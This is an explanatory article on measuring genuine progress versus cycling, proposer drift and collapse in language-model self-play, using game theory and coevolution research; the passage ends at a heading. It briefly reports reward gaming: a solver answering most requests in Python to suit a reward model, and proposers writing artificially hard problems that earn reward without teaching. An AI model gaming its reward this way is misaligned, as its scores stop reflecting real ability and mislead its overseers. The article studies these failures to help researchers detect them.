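# Distinguishing genuine progress from cycling and drift in language model self-play

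## How language model self-play works and what counts as progress

In self-play, a machine learning system trains on tasks or against opponents that it produces itself. The method became well known through game-playing programs such as TD-Gammon (backgammon) in the 1990s and later AlphaGo (Go) and OpenAI Five (Dota 2), which improved by playing against copies of themselves. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Training such a model to reason usually takes many problems with known answers, which people have to write and check. If the model writes its own problems, people no longer have to do this work, and the problems can become harder as the model improves.

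Self-play also makes progress hard to measure, because the problems change whenever the model changes, so scores from two stages of training come from different tests. The score can rise or hold steady whether the model is improving, cycling through old strategies, or drifting toward problems that teach it nothing. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) note that "better" in any self-improving system means better according to some evaluator. They use "verifier" only for evaluators with soundness guarantees, such as proof checkers, and "judge" for learned or prompted evaluators without such guarantees.

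### Three forms of loop

In a proposer–solver loop, a proposer writes problems and a solver answers them. The proposer earns a reward for problems that suit the solver's current ability, and the solver earns one for correct answers. The proposer is also called a challenger, questioner, conjecturer or teacher. One model can fill both roles under different instructions, or each role can have its own model.

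In a competitive game, two copies of a model play each other. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker (a three-card version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. A single model played both seats and was rewarded only at the end of the game, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Because one seat's gain is the other's loss, the average reward over the two seats is zero in every game, so it can't be used to measure how strong the model is.

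A judged loop is used for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as following open-ended instructions. A judge scores or compares the model's answers, and the model is trained toward the ones rated higher. In the self-rewarding variant, which *Dr. Zero* (2026) summarises, the model judges its own outputs. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a separate reward model to score the answers, and rewards the challenger more when the solver scores lower. *J-Zero* (2026) makes the judge a third role alongside the challenger and solver. The weakness of judged loops is that a high score may reflect a quirk of the judge. With one reward model, Kuba and colleagues found that the solver answered most requests in Python code, even when code clearly didn't help.

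### One round of a proposer–solver loop

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one model for both roles and a Python interpreter as the verifier. In one of its three task types, the solver predicts a program's output. A round runs as follows.

1. The model, acting as proposer, sees a few of its own past tasks and an instruction to produce something different. It writes a program and an input: say, a function that doubles the even numbers in a list, with the input [1, 2, 3].
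2. Python runs the program. A filter throws out programs that crash, return nothing or call packages on a list of risky ones. Python then runs the program again, and the filter throws it out if the two outputs differ. The output that survives, here [1, 4, 3], becomes the correct answer.
3. The model, now acting as solver, sees the program and the input and tries several times to predict the output. The share of correct attempts is the solve rate, which determines the proposer's reward.
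4. Python compares each of the solver's training answers with the correct one. A correct answer earns 1. The basic reward for a wrong answer is 0, which the full scheme lowers to −0.5, with −1 for an answer in the wrong format.
5. A single update changes the model's weights on the strength of both roles' rewards, and the next round begins.

In the other two task types, the solver must either find an input that makes a given program produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The process started from one program, which returns its input unchanged.

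The Python run supplies the correct answer and keeps faulty problems out of training. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separates these two functions and calls the filter a data gate. The paper argues that a designer can tighten or loosen the gate without changing the reward, and vice versa.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two models on mathematics questions in ordinary language, without a program to verify the answers. The models start from the same base model and train in turn. For five steps, the challenger learns to write questions while the solver stays frozen. The challenger is then frozen and writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer to each question becomes its pseudo-label, which training treats as correct. The data gate keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the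 pseudo-label. The solver then trains for fifteen steps on the remaining questions, earning 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other, and the cycle repeats.

Reinforcement learning uses these rewards to update the model. In R-Zero's version, the model produces several responses to the same prompt, and the update makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If all the responses get the same reward, none is above or below average, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. This is one reason to avoid problems that the solver always or never gets right.

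Whether a majority vote is an acceptable substitute for a verifier depends on the subject. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote for arithmetic, where checking a sum takes about as much work as computing it. For programming, the proposer writes unit tests, because running a test is easier than writing a correct program. The proposer doesn't supply the answers itself, because it comes from the same model as the solver and is equally prone to error. A majority vote has a similar weakness, since ten attempts by one model can share the same mistake. Huang and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels used to train their solver against answers from GPT-4o, a stronger outside model that they assumed was always right. They found that 79% of the labels were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third.

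### What the proposer earns

The two systems also reward their proposers differently. In Absolute Zero the reward is 1 minus the solve rate, except that a problem which every attempt solves, or which no attempt solves, earns 0. In R-Zero the reward depends on s, the share of answers that agree with the majority, and it peaks where s is one half. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, write it as min(s, 1−s), the smaller of the agreeing share and the rest. The formula in the R-Zero paper, 1 − 2|s − ½|, gives exactly twice that number and ranks questions in the same order. For ten attempts at one problem the rewards come out like this:

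| Attempts that are correct (Absolute Zero) or agree with the majority (R-Zero) | 1 minus solve rate | min(s, 1−s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 | cannot occur |
| 1 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward to the hardest problem that the solver still gets right once, although they describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. R-Zero's reward favours problems on which the solver's answers split evenly, and Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason. If p is the chance of success, a reward that is either 1 or 0 has variance p(1−p), which sets a lower bound on how far the solver still is from the best possible one. This variance is largest at p = ½, where it is 0.25, compared with 0.09 at p = 0.1.

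That argument treats p as the chance of being right, but s measures only agreement among the solver's answers. Suppose a question omits a condition and so has two reasonable readings. If the solver's ten answers split five to five, s is 0.5 and the question earns the maximum reward, even though it has no single right answer and chance decides the pseudo-label. Absolute Zero's gate blocks this failure because it admits only programs that gave the same output twice. It does not block pointlessly difficult programs. A program that arbitrarily nests forty operations earns a reward of 0.9 if the solver gets it right once in ten attempts.

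R-Zero also subtracts a penalty for repetition, equal to the share of the current batch that closely resembles the question in wording. A question in a cluster that makes up a fifth of the batch therefore loses 0.2. Earlier batches don't affect the penalty.

### Five outcomes and how to observe them

Genuine progress is improvement that also appears on tasks or against opponents that the training loop did not produce and does not adapt to. Researchers can detect it by saving copies of the model at different points in training, called checkpoints, and evaluating them all with the same measure from outside the loop. This can be a held-out probe, which is a test that the loop never trains on or uses to choose checkpoints. In a game, it can be an anchor opponent, which stays fixed throughout. The model has progressed if later checkpoints score higher by more than chance would explain. A flat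 score is weaker evidence that the model has not progressed, because it may have improved at something the test does not measure, such as algebra when the test covers only geometry.

Cycling means returning to earlier strategies or problem types, so that each version beats the last without lasting gain. In a game, it would show as a newer checkpoint losing to an old one that its predecessors had beaten. In a proposer–solver loop, the signs are that new problems resemble those of earlier rounds and that the solver's skill at each type of problem rises when the type appears and falls when it disappears. Li and colleagues looked for the first sign and found that similarity to earlier rounds rose during self-play while the repetition penalty fell, a pattern they call "cross-iteration mode cycling". Their measurement shows that problems recur, but this does not by itself establish that the solver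 gains nothing, since a solver can get better at a type of problem that keeps coming back.

Proposer drift is a shift in the proposer's problems toward ones that earn reward but do not help the solver improve. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) attribute the plateaus in long self-play runs to this drift, in which the proposer ends up writing artificially complex problems. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) suggests why language is more exposed to drift than board games. The rules of a game limit what a player can do, so making a position hard generally means finding one that is strategically demanding. Ordinary language has no comparable rules to ensure that a question is hard for a good reason, and a proposer can settle on a few templates that reliably make the solver's answers disagree.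 The direct test for drift is to train two copies of the same solver, one on early problems and one on late problems, and compare their gains on a held-out probe. If the late problems earn the proposer as much reward as the early ones but produce smaller gains, the proposer has drifted.

Saturation means that the held-out probe score stops rising as training continues, but the model keeps what it has learned. It can happen because of drift, because the solver has reached the limit of what a model of its size can learn, or because the proposer has run out of new problems. A plateau alone is therefore not enough to identify the cause.

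Collapse means that the score on the held-out probe falls below its level before self-play. In an experiment by Pu and colleagues, the data gate was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement among its own sixteen answers, whether or not they were right. Its accuracy at predicting program outputs fell from 0.14 before training to below 0.01, while the agreement reward was near its maximum. Huang and colleagues use the word more loosely, for the later decline in their R-Zero runs, even though the models still scored higher than they had at the start.

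### A solver that scores 50% in every round

The score a loop reports during training is a poor guide to which of these outcomes is happening. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which presents a variant of R-Zero, includes a training curve in which the solver's accuracy reward drops sharply each time the challenger provides new questions. These drops are not evidence that the solver has suddenly become worse. The obvious remedy is to look only at the solver's scores on fresh problems, before it has trained on them.

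Suppose a solver scores 50% on fresh problems in every round. R-Zero's design roughly aims for this, since the challenger's reward peaks at an even split and the gate removes questions far from it. Three different training histories can produce these same scores.

The solver may be making steady progress even if its score on fresh problems stays at 50%. Suppose each round raises both the solver's ability and the difficulty of the problems by one step, so that fresh problems are always level with the solver. Suppose also that the chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, along the standard logistic curve: 50% when they are level, 73% when the solver is one step ahead, 88% at two steps and 95% at three.

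A self-play run may be going in a circle. For example, the proposer might rotate through algebra, counting and geometry, with the solver starting at 50% on each. Training on one type raises the solver's score on it to 90%, and each round spent on another type lowers that score by 20 points, to a minimum of 50%. By the time algebra returns in round 4, the solver's algebra score has fallen back to 50%.

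The proposer may instead have drifted. For example, it may write questions that omit a condition, so that half of the solver's answers follow one reading and half follow the other. The solver then scores 50% against the pseudo-labels every time but learns nothing.

The table shows the results that other measurements would give. "Round 4 solver" means the solver when it receives the round 4 problems. The fixed test consists of problems at the round 1 level, split equally among the three types.

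| Measurement | Steady progress | Circle | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each round's solver on fresh problems | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Round 4 solver on the problems of rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 95%, 88%, 73% | 50%, 70%, 90% | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Round 1 solver on the problems of round 4 | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Solvers of rounds 1 to 4 on the fixed test | 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% | 50%, 63%, 70%, 70% | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% |

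Comparing the solver only with the previous round is misleading because cycling can look better than steady progress. The round 4 solver gets 90% on round 3's problems if it is cycling and only 73% if it is making steady progress. The difference shows up only on problems from before round 3. The overall score on the fixed test can also mislead. Under cycling, it rises at first and then stays at 70%, which looks like saturation. Only a breakdown by problem type shows that the scores on algebra, counting and geometry are rising and falling in turn.

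Drift is harder to identify than the table's column suggests. A solver that trains on ambiguous questions may learn which reading the majority tends to choose. It would then score better on old questions marked against the old pseudo-labels, and the result in the table's second row would start to look like progress. Two further measurements address this problem. An independent source can mark the answers and flag questions that have no answer, and the experiment with two copies of one solver can show whether training on the late problems still improves it.

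The published figures for R-Zero are close to this flat record. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of three rounds and marked the answers against GPT-4o's. Each round's solver was tested on that round's questions, and the scores were 59.0%, 51.5% and 50.5%, which alone would suggest a slight decline. But the first-round solver scored 59%, 53% and 47% on the same three sets, and they conclude that the challenger was making its questions harder. That explanation is reasonable but probably incomplete, because a fixed solver also loses points when more of the questions are badly posed, and the pseudo-labels were becoming less reliable over the same rounds. On the last set, the newest solver beat the first-round solver by 3.5 points. With 200 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so this comparison is too imprecise to show how much the solver improved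 between the first and third rounds.

Evidence for distinguishing progress from cycling and drift comes from game theory, experiments in artificial evolution, leagues of game-playing programs and tests against fixed opponents. For language models, it also comes from training records, comparisons between checkpoints, controlled experiments, held-out tests and studies of model judges.

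## Theory: why beating the last version can lead in a circle

Suppose a self-play run in rock-paper-scissors starts with a player that always chooses rock. The player that beats it always chooses paper, the next always chooses scissors, and the one after that always chooses rock. Every version beats its predecessor, but the fourth version is identical to the first. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) state in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play assumes a version that beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones, an assumption that fails here.

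A rating computed only from matches between successive versions keeps climbing for as long as the run continues, even when the versions are going in a circle. Elo, the best-known rating system, gives each player a number and predicts the result of a match from the difference between the two players' numbers. Take a noisy form of the game in which the better choice wins 75% of the time. If each version plays only its predecessor, its rating settles 191 points above the predecessor's on the scale used in chess. The fourth version ends up about 573 points above the first, which implies a 96% chance of beating it. The true chance is 50%, because the two versions are the same player.

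### Splitting a table of results into two parts

To find such circles, researchers put the results of all the pairings in a table. If player i beats player j with probability p, the entry A_ij is the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). An even match gives 0, a 73% chance of winning gives 1.0 and a 27% chance gives −1.0. One player's win is the other's loss, so A_ji equals −A_ij, a property called antisymmetry. The following table shows the log-odds that the row beats the column in the noisy game.

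| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| Paper | 1.1 | 0 | −1.1 |
| Scissors | −1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) splits any table of this kind into a transitive part and a cyclic part. The strength of player i, r_i, is the mean of row i, including the zero for the player against itself. The transitive part of each entry is the difference in strength, r_i − r_j. The cyclic part is the remainder, A_ij − (r_i − r_j). In rock-paper-scissors, every row has a mean of zero, so the whole table is cyclic. The 2019 paper extends the split from finite tables to all the agents that a neural network could represent.

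Most games have both a transitive part and a cyclic part. Suppose A beats B by 1.0, B beats C by 1.0, and A beats C by 0.5. Each player's strength is its average margin against all three players, counting 0 against itself. This gives (0 + 1.0 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5 for A, (−1.0 + 0 + 1.0)/3 = 0 for B, and (−0.5 − 1.0 + 0)/3 = −0.5 for C.

| Match | Log-odds | Difference in strength | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
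| A against B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B against C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C against A | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The remainders form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.5. The squares of the log-odds add up to 2.25. Differences in strength account for 1.5 of this and the remainders for 0.75, so one third of the total is cyclic.

In this example, A beats both of the others and B beats C, so the game is transitive in the ordinary sense. It still has a cyclic part because the margins do not add up. For one strength number per player to explain all the results, A's lead over C would have to be 2.0, and it is only 0.5. If C, B and A were three successive versions in a self-play run, adding the margins from successive matches would give A an 88% chance of beating C, when the true figure is 62%. The run would have made progress, but much less than the successive matches indicate.

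Adding up the log-odds around each group of three players is a quick check for a cyclic part. The total here is 1.0 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, and Elo ratings can reproduce a table exactly only if every such total is zero. The check covers only the players in the table, so a table containing just rock and paper looks perfectly transitive. Balduzzi and colleagues warn in the 2019 paper that a seemingly inferior agent may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet.

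### What Elo ratings leave out

Elo ratings are running estimates of player strength in the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of one player beating another equal the difference between their strengths. After each match, the winner takes points from the loser, with more points changing hands if the result was unexpected. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Elo is still widely used, including for language models in Chatbot Arena.

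When every player meets every other equally often, Elo ratings settle once each player's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. The ratings therefore reflect those totals but not who beat whom. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example from Go in the 2018 paper. A version of AlphaGo with a value network won 70% of its games against a version with a policy network. The policy-network version beat a program called Zen every time, but Zen won 60% of its games against the value-network version. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. A version of Elo with two extra numbers per player, which can represent a cycle, gave the right favourite in all three. Extra numbers would improve the fit in any case, so Elo's errors are more informative than the other version's success.

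The ratings also depend on which matches are played. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that whenever a table has a cyclic part, at least two schedules of matches lead to different final ratings. When the matches form a chain, the rating gap between two players is the sum of the log-odds along the chain between them, which is why the rating in rock-paper-scissors climbs forever. In the example with A, B and C, suppose A and B each play only C. A's rating settles 0.5 above C's and B's 1.0 above C's, so B ranks above A even though A beats B.

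A full schedule does not fully solve the problem. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo can misrank players even when the game has no cycles of wins. Suppose the first player beats each of the other two 55% of the time, and the second beats the third 95% of the time. The first player's average win rate is 55% and the second's is 70%, so Elo ranks the second player higher, even though the first beats both of the others more often than not.

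Copies of a player also distort ratings. In a game of rock-paper-scissors where the favored player almost always wins (log-odds of 4.6), all three players have mean log-odds of zero. Balduzzi and colleagues found that adding a second copy of scissors raised rock's mean log-odds to 1.15 and lowered paper's to −1.15. Self-play runs produce many nearly identical checkpoints, so a rating computed over all of them can depend on how often the researchers saved the model.

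### Nash averaging

The 2018 paper proposes Nash averaging, which evaluates each player against a mixture of opponents that the table determines. It relies on a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option one third of the time.

The method treats the table of log-odds as a game between two imaginary managers, each of whom picks a mixture of players to field. An equilibrium of this game is a mixture that no other mixture beats on average, and if there are several, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Each player's score is its average log-odds against that mixture. Adding a copy of scissors doesn't change the scores, because the two copies share the weight that one had before.

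For A, B and C, the equilibrium puts all its weight on A, since A beats both others. The scores are 0 for A, −1.0 for B and −0.5 for C. C ranks above B, even though B beats C, because C loses to A by less. Nash averaging is good at identifying the strongest players, but it can order the others in ways few people would accept. Balduzzi and colleagues also show that a slight change in the table can make the equilibrium jump from a mixture to a single player. When the method compares agents on tasks, it puts its weight on the tasks that are hardest for the best agents. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) calls this "adversarial task selection" and objects that evaluators cannot give important tasks more weight by repeating them.

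### Exploitability

Exploitability is how much the best counter-strategy would win against a given player. If a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a player that always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper beats it every time. A player that chooses rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time has an exploitability of 0.25, because always choosing paper against it wins half the games and loses a quarter. A player that chooses all three equally often has an exploitability of 0. Some papers add the possible gains of both players, which doubles these figures.

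Rock, paper, scissors and the second rock all have an exploitability of 1, so three successive wins over the previous version made no progress by this measure.

Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only in games small enough for them to find the best counter-strategy. In larger games they have to train an attacker, and if it fails to win, they may just have trained it badly. Exploitability also doesn't measure how well a player takes advantage of weak opponents. In a game with a move that always forces a draw, a player that used it every time would have an exploitability of zero but would never win.

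### Fictitious play

One way to avoid going in circles is to train against all past opponents instead of only the latest. In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced around 1950, each player chooses the best reply to the mixture of all the opponent's past choices.

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) describes rock-paper-scissors players who choose rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on in ever longer runs. The table below follows from Wang's formulas.

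| Rounds played | Times each player chose rock, paper and scissors | Exploitability of the average | Exploitability of the latest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1, 3 and 5 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 900 | 280, 300 and 320 | 0.022 | 1 |
| 90,000 | 29,800, 30,000 and 30,200 | 0.0022 | 1 |

In fictitious play, the average of a player's choices approaches the even mixture, but the latest choice keeps cycling. A researcher who keeps only the final version of the player therefore loses the progress, because it exists only in the average.

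Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average converges to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options, but her proof does not show how quickly. In rock-paper-scissors, reducing exploitability to a tenth of its value takes a hundred times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that no zero-sum game would be slower than that, apart from a constant factor. Wang disproved the conjecture with a game of ten options per player, which needs about a thousand times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that convergence can be slower still. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k+1)² − 5 options in which exploitability shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/k) after t rounds. With k = 5, the game has 31 options, and reducing exploitability to a tenth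 takes about 100,000 times as many rounds.

Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play may not even converge. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors, found by Lloyd Shapley in 1964, in which fictitious play never reaches equilibrium. It does converge in potential games, which include games where all players receive the same payoff. However, *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that this takes exponentially long in the worst case.

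### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play assumes that a player can work out the exact best reply. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a more general method for neural networks, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

1. Each player starts with a population of one strategy, which acts at random.
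2. The strategies in the populations play each other, and the average results go into a table.
3. A rule assigns a weight to each strategy in the table, which gives a mixture of opponents.
4. For each player, reinforcement learning trains a new strategy against opponents sampled from that mixture.
5. The new strategies join the populations, and the process returns to step 2.

The weighting rule determines the training method. Putting all the weight on the newest strategy reproduces the circle in rock-paper-scissors, and giving every past strategy equal weight amounts to fictitious play. Taking the weights from the equilibrium of the table gives an older method called double oracle. Starting from rock, double oracle adds paper and then scissors, as simple self-play does. The equilibrium is then the even mixture, and the process stops because no new strategy can beat it.

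With exact replies, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game, but it may have to add every possible strategy first. Until then, according to *Self-Play PSRO* (2022), the exploitability of the mixture may increase by any amount, so a temporary rise is not evidence that the method has failed. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) presents a variant that chooses the mixture's weights against an opponent who can use any strategy in the game. With exact replies, its exploitability never rises from one round to the next. Double oracle can also be slow even when the solution is simple. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) describes games with a number of states proportional to k, whose equilibrium mixes only two strategies per player, but in which double oracle can take at least 2^(k−1) rounds, which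 is more than a million for k = 21.

With neural networks the replies are only approximate, so evidence has to come from experiments. Lanctot and colleagues trained agents only with each other on a game of laser tag, repeated the same training several times, and then paired agents from different runs. On a small map the agents' average reward was 34% lower than with their own training partners, and on another map it was 72% lower. A parallel version of PSRO reduced these losses to 5.5% and 15%.

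They also compared PSRO with a neural form of fictitious play on Leduc poker, a simplified game with a six-card deck. Exploitability fell faster under PSRO at first but then levelled off, and fictitious play ended with lower exploitability. PSRO nevertheless scored higher against a fixed set of opponents. Which method made more progress depends on whether the aim is to be hard to beat or to beat particular opponents.

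Some of the benefit of these methods may come simply from keeping old versions. In the 2019 paper, Balduzzi and colleagues tested several methods on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each divide ten coins among three areas and the higher bid wins each area. The final agent from ordinary self-play did worst, but the population of all the agents that self-play had produced slightly outperformed both equal weighting and equilibrium weighting. In a second, related game, self-play also did worst, though by a smaller margin.

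### The spinning top hypothesis

How much this matters in practice depends on how common cycles are among the strategies that training visits. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that games people enjoy have a common shape, in which height represents strength and width represents the amount of cycling among players of similar strength. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, and widest at intermediate skill, where many styles of play counter one another. It narrows again toward the top, where skill decides most games.

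Czarnecki and colleagues prove that very long cycles exist. Suppose each player can pass n bits to the other through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. Then, for any pattern of wins and losses among about 2^n strategies, there is a set of strategies that produces it. Each strategy uses its opening moves to identify itself, looks up the result that the pattern requires, and plays to win or lose accordingly. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern among 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Training that rewards winning is unlikely to produce such strategies, because they lose on purpose when the pattern requires it. The theorem also does not show at what skill levels the cycles occur, as Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge.

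The evidence for the shape comes from experiments on nine games. For most of them, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players from two kinds of search program, varying how far each one searched and including some that tried to lose. They took the players in the equilibrium mixture as the top group, removed them, and repeated this with the remaining players. A large group means many players of similar strength counter one another. The groups were largest at intermediate strength in all nine games. In Colonel Blotto, however, they kept growing toward the top.

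They also simulated training by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled. Above a critical size, which varied by game, training reached the strongest players in almost every case. No population size was enough in the disc game, an artificial game made up entirely of cycles.

The main weakness of this evidence is the choice of players. Even noughts and crosses has more than 10^567 strategies, so 1,000 search programs are a tiny sample, and the shape may partly reflect how Czarnecki and colleagues built them. *JiangJun* (2023) provides some independent support from human play. It analysed more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and also found the most cycling at middling ratings.

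If the hypothesis is right, a player that starts out strong needs fewer past opponents to keep improving. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that learning from human examples gives a player such a start. That would be encouraging for language models, which learn from human text before self-play begins. But the researchers know of no simple way to find out how wide a particular game is at a given level, so they have to settle the question by measurement, as with the cycles among card-game agents described in the section on fixed outside opponents.

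### What carries over to a proposer and a solver

Most of these results concern symmetric games, in which any player can face any other. They apply directly to language models that play each other at noughts and crosses or poker, but not to a proposer and a solver, which have different roles, so that two solvers cannot play each other. The 2019 paper by Balduzzi and colleagues explicitly excludes games between a setter and a solver.

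Whether the game is zero-sum depends on the proposer's reward. Kuba and colleagues have the challenger minimise the same reward that the solver maximises, which makes the basic game zero-sum. Absolute Zero comes close. Whenever the solver gets a problem right at least once, its average basic reward and the proposer's add up to 1, and a game with a constant total works like a zero-sum game. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes proposer rewards like Absolute Zero's as common. R-Zero is further from zero-sum. If agreement among the solver's answers rises from 20% to 40%, both roles get more reward, but if it rises from 60% to 80%, the solver gets more and the challenger gets less.

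Robinson's proof for fictitious play covers any two-player zero-sum game, even when the players have different options, so the difference between the roles is not an obstacle in itself. The guarantee does not extend to games whose rewards are not zero-sum, as in R-Zero, but such a loop does not have to go in circles. The proof also does not cover the zero-sum loop that Kuba and colleagues describe, because that loop makes gradual updates against the current challenger instead of finding the best reply to all past ones. PSRO can run with any rewards, but outside zero-sum games it also has no general guarantee about what it will reach.

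Self-play could reach an equilibrium without making genuine progress, because an equilibrium requires only that neither role can increase its reward by changing alone. A proposer could stay there indefinitely by writing pointlessly difficult programs if the solver cannot learn to do better on them.

Comparing checkpoints by exploitability is informative only if the researcher limits which problems count, for example to school geometry. Without a limit, the best counter-strategy to a solver is the hardest problem anyone could set. Every current solver fails on some valid problem, so all solvers would have about the same, maximal exploitability.

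The split into two parts carries over in a modified form. The 2018 paper by Balduzzi and colleagues includes a version for agents and tasks, in which a table records each agent's score on each task. Once the overall mean is subtracted from every score, an agent's skill is the mean of its row, and a task's difficulty is the mean of its column with the sign reversed. The remainder is the part of each adjusted score that skill minus difficulty does not explain. The next table applies this to two invented cases, each with an earlier and a later solver and the problems from their two rounds.

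| | Earlier problems | Later problems |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement: earlier solver | 50% | 27% |
| Improvement: later solver | 73% | 50% |
| Exchange: earlier solver | 73% | 50% |
| Exchange: later solver | 50% | 73% |

In the first case, the log-odds are 0 and −1 for the earlier solver and 1 and 0 for the later one. Skill and difficulty explain all four figures, and the later solver is better by 1.0. In the second case, the solvers are equally skilled and the problems equally difficult, so every figure in the table is a remainder of +0.5 or −0.5. The later solver has gained one ability and lost another. Such remainders show that a single skill score does not fully describe the solvers, but they do not prove that the run is cycling, because a solver can specialise without ever returning to its old strategies.

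Here too, ratings depend on who plays whom, if each solver and each round's problems count as players. When every solver faces only its own round's problems, the results form separate pairs, with nothing connecting one round to the next. If each solver also faces the previous round's problems, the results form a chain. Skill and difficulty numbers can fit any chain exactly, so a cyclic part cannot show up, however large it is. It can show up only when another test closes a loop, for example when the first solver also attempts the round 2 problems, as in the table above. The section on comparing every checkpoint with every other covers such tests and a toy model of a proposer that chases a solver. Judged loops have another possible source of cycles, because the judge's own preferences between answers may be cyclic.

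## Experiments in artificial evolution: measuring progress when both sides change

Researchers in artificial evolution met the same measurement problem in the 1990s. In artificial evolution, a computer gives each program or simulated robot in a population a score, called its fitness. It then copies the best ones with random changes and repeats the process for hundreds or thousands of generations. In competitive coevolution, two populations, such as predators and prey, evolve together, and each member's fitness depends on its results against the other population.

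*A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) credits W. Daniel Hillis with introducing the approach in 1990. Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that sort a list of numbers, alongside a population of test lists. A network gained fitness by sorting the lists, and a list gained fitness when a network failed on it, much like a solver and an adversarial proposer today. A researcher can also score a sorting network without coevolving opponents, but Miconi (2007) points out in *The Road to Everywhere* that predators and prey offer no obvious measure of that kind.

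### The Red Queen effect

The biologist Leigh Van Valen argued in 1973 that species have to keep adapting just to survive, because their competitors, predators and prey are adapting too. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that it takes "all the running you can do, to keep in the same ...". In coevolution experiments, the Red Queen effect means that you can't tell whether either side has improved from their scores against each other, because both are changing. Simione and Nolfi (2019) explain in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* that if fitness is flat, both populations may have stalled or both may be improving at the same rate. If one population's fitness rises, it may have improved or its opponents may have become worse.

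The effect is compatible with real progress. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1979 that modern predators may be no better at catching modern prey than Eocene predators, some 40 million years ago, were at catching Eocene prey. Modern predators might still catch Eocene prey easily. Biologists cannot test this directly, but researchers who run evolution on a computer can save old generations and match them against new ones.

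It is also compatible with cycling. Simione and Nolfi describe a cycle that needs only two strategies on each side. The first population plays A, which beats the second population's B. The second population switches to C, which beats A, so the first switches to D, which beats C. The second then goes back to B, which beats D, and the first goes back to A. The table shows the first population's results, measured in each generation just after it has switched.

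| First population | Against B (generation 1) | Against C (generation 2) | Against B (generation 3) | Against C (generation 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (generation 1) | win | loss | win | loss |
| D (generation 2) | loss | win | loss | win |
| A (generation 3) | win | loss | win | loss |
| D (generation 4) | loss | win | loss | win |

The fitness record contains only the diagonal cells, where the first population wins every time. The cells below the diagonal show the cycling, because the champion of generation 4 loses to the opponents of generations 1 and 3.

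### Matches between generations

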